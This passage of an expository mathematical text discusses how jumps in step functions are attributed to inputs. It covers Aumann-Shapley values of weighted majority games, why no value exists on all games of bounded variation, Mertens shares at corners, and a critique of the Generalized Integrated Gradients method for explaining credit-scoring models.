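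Trained units usually have weights of both signs. For them the formula is justified as a limit of smoothed functions, not by a uniqueness theorem. Averaging the function over random noise gives the same limit for any noise with a density, because close to the crossing the averaged function depends only on the distance from the boundary. But merely approximating the step with smooth functions is not enough to determine the shares. Let $s$ be the sigmoid, and consider

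$$s\bigl(n(x_1+x_2-1)+c\sin(n(x_1-x_2))\bigr),\qquad |c|\le1 .$$

These functions are non-decreasing and converge to the step everywhere off the boundary, but their shares on the diagonal converge to $\bigl(\tfrac{1+c}2,\tfrac{1-c}2\bigr)$.

### Majority games

Game theorists studied jumps as a model of voting. In a weighted majority game, a coalition $S$ has worth 1 if its total weight $\mu(S)$ reaches a quota $q$, and 0 otherwise. When no single player has positive weight, the game is a step function of a nonatomic measure.

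Aumann and Shapley's book covers jumps with a space of games called $bv'NA$. The space contains the games $f(\mu)$, where $\mu$ is a nonatomic measure with total 1 and $f$ is a function of bounded variation on $[0,1]$ with $f(0)=0$. The function must be continuous at 0 and at 1 but may jump in between. The space also contains finite sums of these games and the limits of those sums in the variation norm. Aumann and Shapley proved that the space has exactly one value. It assigns $f(1)\mu$ to the game $f(\mu)$, as symmetry and efficiency require, so in a majority game each coalition's payoff is its weight.

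Proving that such a value exists takes more work, because different sums $\sum_if_i(\mu_i)$ can describe the same game, and they must all give the same result $\sum_if_i(1)\mu_i$. Neyman outlines a proof based on the identity

$$f_i(1)\,\mu_i(S)=\lim_{\varepsilon\to0}\frac1\varepsilon\int_0^{1-\varepsilon}\bigl[f_i(t+\varepsilon\mu_i(S))-f_i(t)\bigr]dt .$$

The two terms cancel except near the ends of the interval, where $f_i$ is continuous. By a theorem of Lyapunov, for each $t$ there are coalitions $T\subset R$ such that $\mu_i(T)=t$ and $\mu_i(R)=t+\varepsilon\mu_i(S)$ for all $i$ at once. The brackets therefore add up to $v(R)-v(T)$, which is non-negative if the worth never falls as a coalition grows. If two sums describe the same game, their difference and its negative both describe the zero game, so both have non-negative payoffs, which must then be zero.

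This calculation shifts the time of the jump instead of differentiating the function. Mertens used the same idea in his first derivative, which integrates along the diagonal before taking a limit. For a step with a curved boundary $g=0$, shifting the diagonal by $\tau y$ makes it cross the boundary earlier by about $\tau\sum_jy_j\partial_jg/\sum_j\partial_jg$. The coefficient of $\tau y_j$ is the $j$th share in the jump formula when all demands are 1.

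In a finite majority game, a player's Shapley value is the probability of being the one who brings the total weight up to the quota when the players arrive in random order. If some players are large, these values can be far from proportional to the weights. For example, if three players have weights of 49, 49 and 2 and the quota is 50, any two of them win, so each has a Shapley value of $1/3$. Neyman proved in *Singular Games have Asymptotic Values* (1981) that when the weights are scaled to sum to 1 and the quota is $q$, every coalition's total Shapley value is as close to its weight as we like if the largest weight is small enough compared with $q$ and $1-q$.

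The majority game therefore has an asymptotic value. In *Weighted Majority Games Have Asymptotic Value* (1988), Neyman extended this to populations that contain individually large players. The weights have to be non-negative, because the game has no asymptotic value for a nonatomic measure with total 1 that is negative on some coalitions. Finite games thus also fail to support the jump formula for boundaries whose coefficients have opposite signs.

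### Why no value covers every game

Aumann and Shapley also proved that no value exists on the space $BV$ of all games of bounded variation. A value can still exist on a space that contains many games with jumps, as it does on $bv'NA$. In the standard counterexample for $BV$, the jump occurs at the end.

Let the worth be 1 for the whole population and 0 for every other coalition. Every relabelling leaves this game unchanged, so two groups receive the same payoff whenever a relabelling can exchange them. If we divide the players into two uncountable groups $A$ and $B$, a relabelling can exchange them, so each receives $1/2$. If we then divide $A$ into two uncountable groups, a relabelling can exchange any two of the resulting three groups, so each receives $1/3$, which contradicts $B$ receiving $1/2$.

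The same conflict exists in cost sharing. Let $F$ be 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 elsewhere on the unit square. For every $\lambda$ between 0 and 1, $F$ is the step function that equals 1 exactly when $\lambda x_1+(1-\lambda)x_2\ge1$. The consistency argument above would therefore require the shares of this single function to be $(\lambda,1-\lambda)$ for every such $\lambda$. A jump in the middle of the path does not cause this conflict, because different values of $\lambda$ then give different functions.

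One solution is to restrict the games. *Values Of Non-Atomic Vector Measure Games* (Neyman, 1998) considers functions of finitely many measures and excludes jumps at the two ends of the diagonal. Another is to require less symmetry. *A Reformulation of Aumann-Shapley Random Order Values of Non-Atomic Games* (2022) credits William Ruckle with proving in 1982 that a value exists on all of $BV$ if it only has to be symmetric under a "locally finite" group of relabellings, meaning that any finite set of relabellings in the group generates a finite subgroup. The staircase rule also extends to all cost functions of bounded variation, using a generalised limit where the ordinary limit does not exist, but it violates consistency.

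### Two jumps at the same moment

The jump formula assumes that the path crosses one surface at a time. Let $F$ be 1 if $x_1\ge1/2$ and $x_2\ge1/2$, and 0 otherwise. The diagonal passes through the corner where the two boundaries meet. On a path just above the diagonal, $x_2$ reaches $1/2$ first without changing the output, and $x_1$ then changes the output from 0 to 1, so the shares are $(1,0)$. On a path just below the diagonal, they are $(0,1)$.

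Averaging over symmetric, independent noise gives the shares $(1/2,1/2)$. If $G$ is the smoothed step for each coordinate, the smoothed function equals $G(u)^2$ on the diagonal, and the first share is $\int G'(u)G(u)\,du=1/2$. Mertens's first derivative gives the same shares.

In game terms, this is a majority vote in two houses. Neyman and Smorodinsky define it as a game that a coalition wins only if it wins in both houses. If the quotas differ, the house with the higher quota decides the outcome near the diagonal, and its members receive the whole payoff. With thresholds of 0.50 for $x_1$ and 0.51 for $x_2$, the shares are therefore $(0,1)$.

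If both houses have the same quota $q$, finite games give a definite answer only in special cases. Neyman reports that no asymptotic value exists when the weights in the two houses differ and $q\ne1/2$. To see why, suppose that $q=2/3$, the houses have no members in common, and one member of the first house has a small block of votes that is still much larger than anyone else's. With probability $2/3$, this member has arrived by time $2/3$, and the first house is slightly ahead of the second. Otherwise, the first house is behind. The house that reaches its quota last gets the payoff, so the first house's share is $1/3$. Its share is $2/3$ if the large block belongs to the second house instead, and $1/2$ if all blocks are equal and small.

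Mertens had a formula for several houses with different quotas before 1988. His 1988 construction, which averages over Cauchy directions, also covers equal quotas. For two houses with disjoint members, it gives each house half of the total, whatever the quota, as symmetry requires.

For boundaries perpendicular to the axes, we can calculate Mertens's shares at a corner without the Cauchy distribution. If $k$ coordinates reach their thresholds at the same time, a random step off the path makes them cross one after another, with all $k!$ orders equally likely. Each coordinate's share is its average contribution over these orders, which is its Shapley value in a game with the $k$ coordinates as players.

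For example, suppose the output is 0 before the corner, 4 if only $x_1$ has crossed its threshold, 1 if only $x_2$ has, and 6 if both have. If $x_1$ crosses first, the shares are $(4,2)$, and if $x_2$ crosses first, they are $(5,1)$, so the Mertens shares are their average, $(4.5,\,1.5)$.

Uniqueness is less settled for such corners than for ordinary jumps. Aumann and Shapley's theorem covers $bv'NA$, and Haimanko's theorems cover continuous functions with kinks, but none of these covers all products of steps. Edhan (2013) found that the values of Mertens and Neyman, the two best-known constructions, agree on a large space of non-differentiable games, up to the choice of generalised limit in Neyman's construction. This agreement does not rule out a different value on that space.

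### Generalized Integrated Gradients

*Generalized Integrated Gradients* (Merrill, Ward and colleagues, 2019) deals with jumps in machine learning models. All five authors worked for ZestFinance, a company that builds credit-scoring models, and they cite their own patent applications on the subject. US lenders have to explain their decisions, and their models often combine tree ensembles with neural networks. Lenders may also convert the combined score into a rank among all applicants, which makes it harder to explain the parts separately.

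The method covers functions of the form

$$f(x)=g(x,D(x)),$$

where $g$ is continuous and $D$ is constant on each cell of a grid. Every boundary of the grid is perpendicular to one axis. The class contains tree ensembles, continuous neural networks and continuous combinations of the two. It does not contain most networks with step activations, JumpReLU units or expert routing, because their boundaries are usually oblique.

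Integrated gradients handles the stretches between jumps. At a jump where the path crosses one boundary, the coordinate perpendicular to that boundary gets the whole change. At a corner where it crosses $k$ boundaries, a coordinate's contribution after $j$ others have crossed has the weight

$$\frac{j!\,(k-j-1)!}{k!}.$$

These are the Shapley weights, so the method gives the same shares as Mertens's rule at such corners. The time needed for an ordinary Shapley calculation grows exponentially with the number of inputs, but here the calculation involves only the coordinates that cross together. Merrill and colleagues typically found that at most a few crossings in a thousand involved more than one boundary.

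Their axioms are completeness, linearity, dummy and symmetry, together with four others:

- Strong symmetry: exchanging two coordinates in the function exchanges their shares.
- Insensitivity to remote change: the shares depend only on the function's values near the path.
- Insensitivity to constant variables: a coordinate with the same value at both ends has a zero share.
- Reflexivity: exchanging the baseline and the input reverses the sign of every share.

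Merrill and colleagues claim that their method is the only one that satisfies all of these. The proof first separates the jumps so that it can treat each one alone. At a corner, it writes the function as a sum of pieces, each nonzero in only one of the $2^k$ regions around the corner. For the region in which all coordinates have crossed, symmetry gives each coordinate a share of $1/k$. Joining two neighbouring regions removes a boundary and reduces the problem to $k-1$ coordinates. Repeating this step gives all the weights. Reflexivity determines the weights for jumps at the endpoints of the path, where the other regions get half their usual weight.

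As printed, however, the axioms contradict one another. For $x_1+x_2$ with baseline $(0,0)$ and input $(3,1)$, linearity, dummy and completeness give the shares $(3,1)$, but symmetry requires equal shares because exchanging the two coordinates leaves the function unchanged. Sundararajan and colleagues avoided this by requiring equal shares only if the coordinates also have equal values in the baseline and in the input.

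With that restriction, the proof no longer works at a corner if the coordinates move by different amounts. Rescaling invariance would repair it, since a change of units can make the movements equal without changing which region is which. For the continuous part, the proof also relies on earlier work for the uniqueness of integrated gradients among rules based on path integrals. The axioms do not include positivity, which the classical proofs need to exclude other rules.

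The theorem also has a gap at ties. It is meant to cover every continuous function, but its formula integrates the gradient between jumps, and the gradient of $\max(x_1,x_2)$ does not exist on the diagonal $x_1=x_2$. Merrill and colleagues describe neural networks as infinitely differentiable everywhere, but the network in their experiments has two ReLU layers, and ReLU is not differentiable at zero.

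They acknowledge that the proof does not extend to oblique boundaries. For a path that crosses one such boundary at a time, they suggest assigning the jump along the boundary's normal. If this suggestion means shares proportional to $\partial_ig$, it omits the factor $a_i$ in the jump formula. For the step $x_1+x_2\ge1$ and the input $(3,1)$, the shares would then be $(1/2,1/2)$ instead of $(3/4,1/4)$, and they would change with the units of measurement.

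The experiments show that the method runs on a range of models, but they provide little evidence that its shares are better than those of other methods. One experiment used 20,000 points in two interlocking half-moons, with a third feature added. For ensembles of 25 trees, the method gave this feature no credit when it was pure noise, some when it was an equal mixture of noise and the correct answer, and all when it was the correct answer itself. This is a useful check, but many methods would pass it.

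Another experiment used points from two overlapping ovals and compared the method with TreeExplainer, which computes Shapley values for tree ensembles. The new method's credits fell into three groups, for the upper oval, the lower oval and the overlap. They matched these regions more closely than TreeExplainer's credits did. Merrill and colleagues counted this as an advantage, but a good division of the output need not match the regions.

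The test closest to the intended use combined 100 randomised trees with a neural network on forest-cover data. Linear and neural models combined their scores, both directly and after conversion to ranks. The order and size of the credits changed from model to model. For instance, converting the scores to ranks raised the credit for elevation in the neural network from 0.755 to 0.947 of the largest credit. No correct answer is available for comparison, so the test shows only that the method can handle such combinations. No later paper seems to have checked the uniqueness proof, although a search could have missed one.
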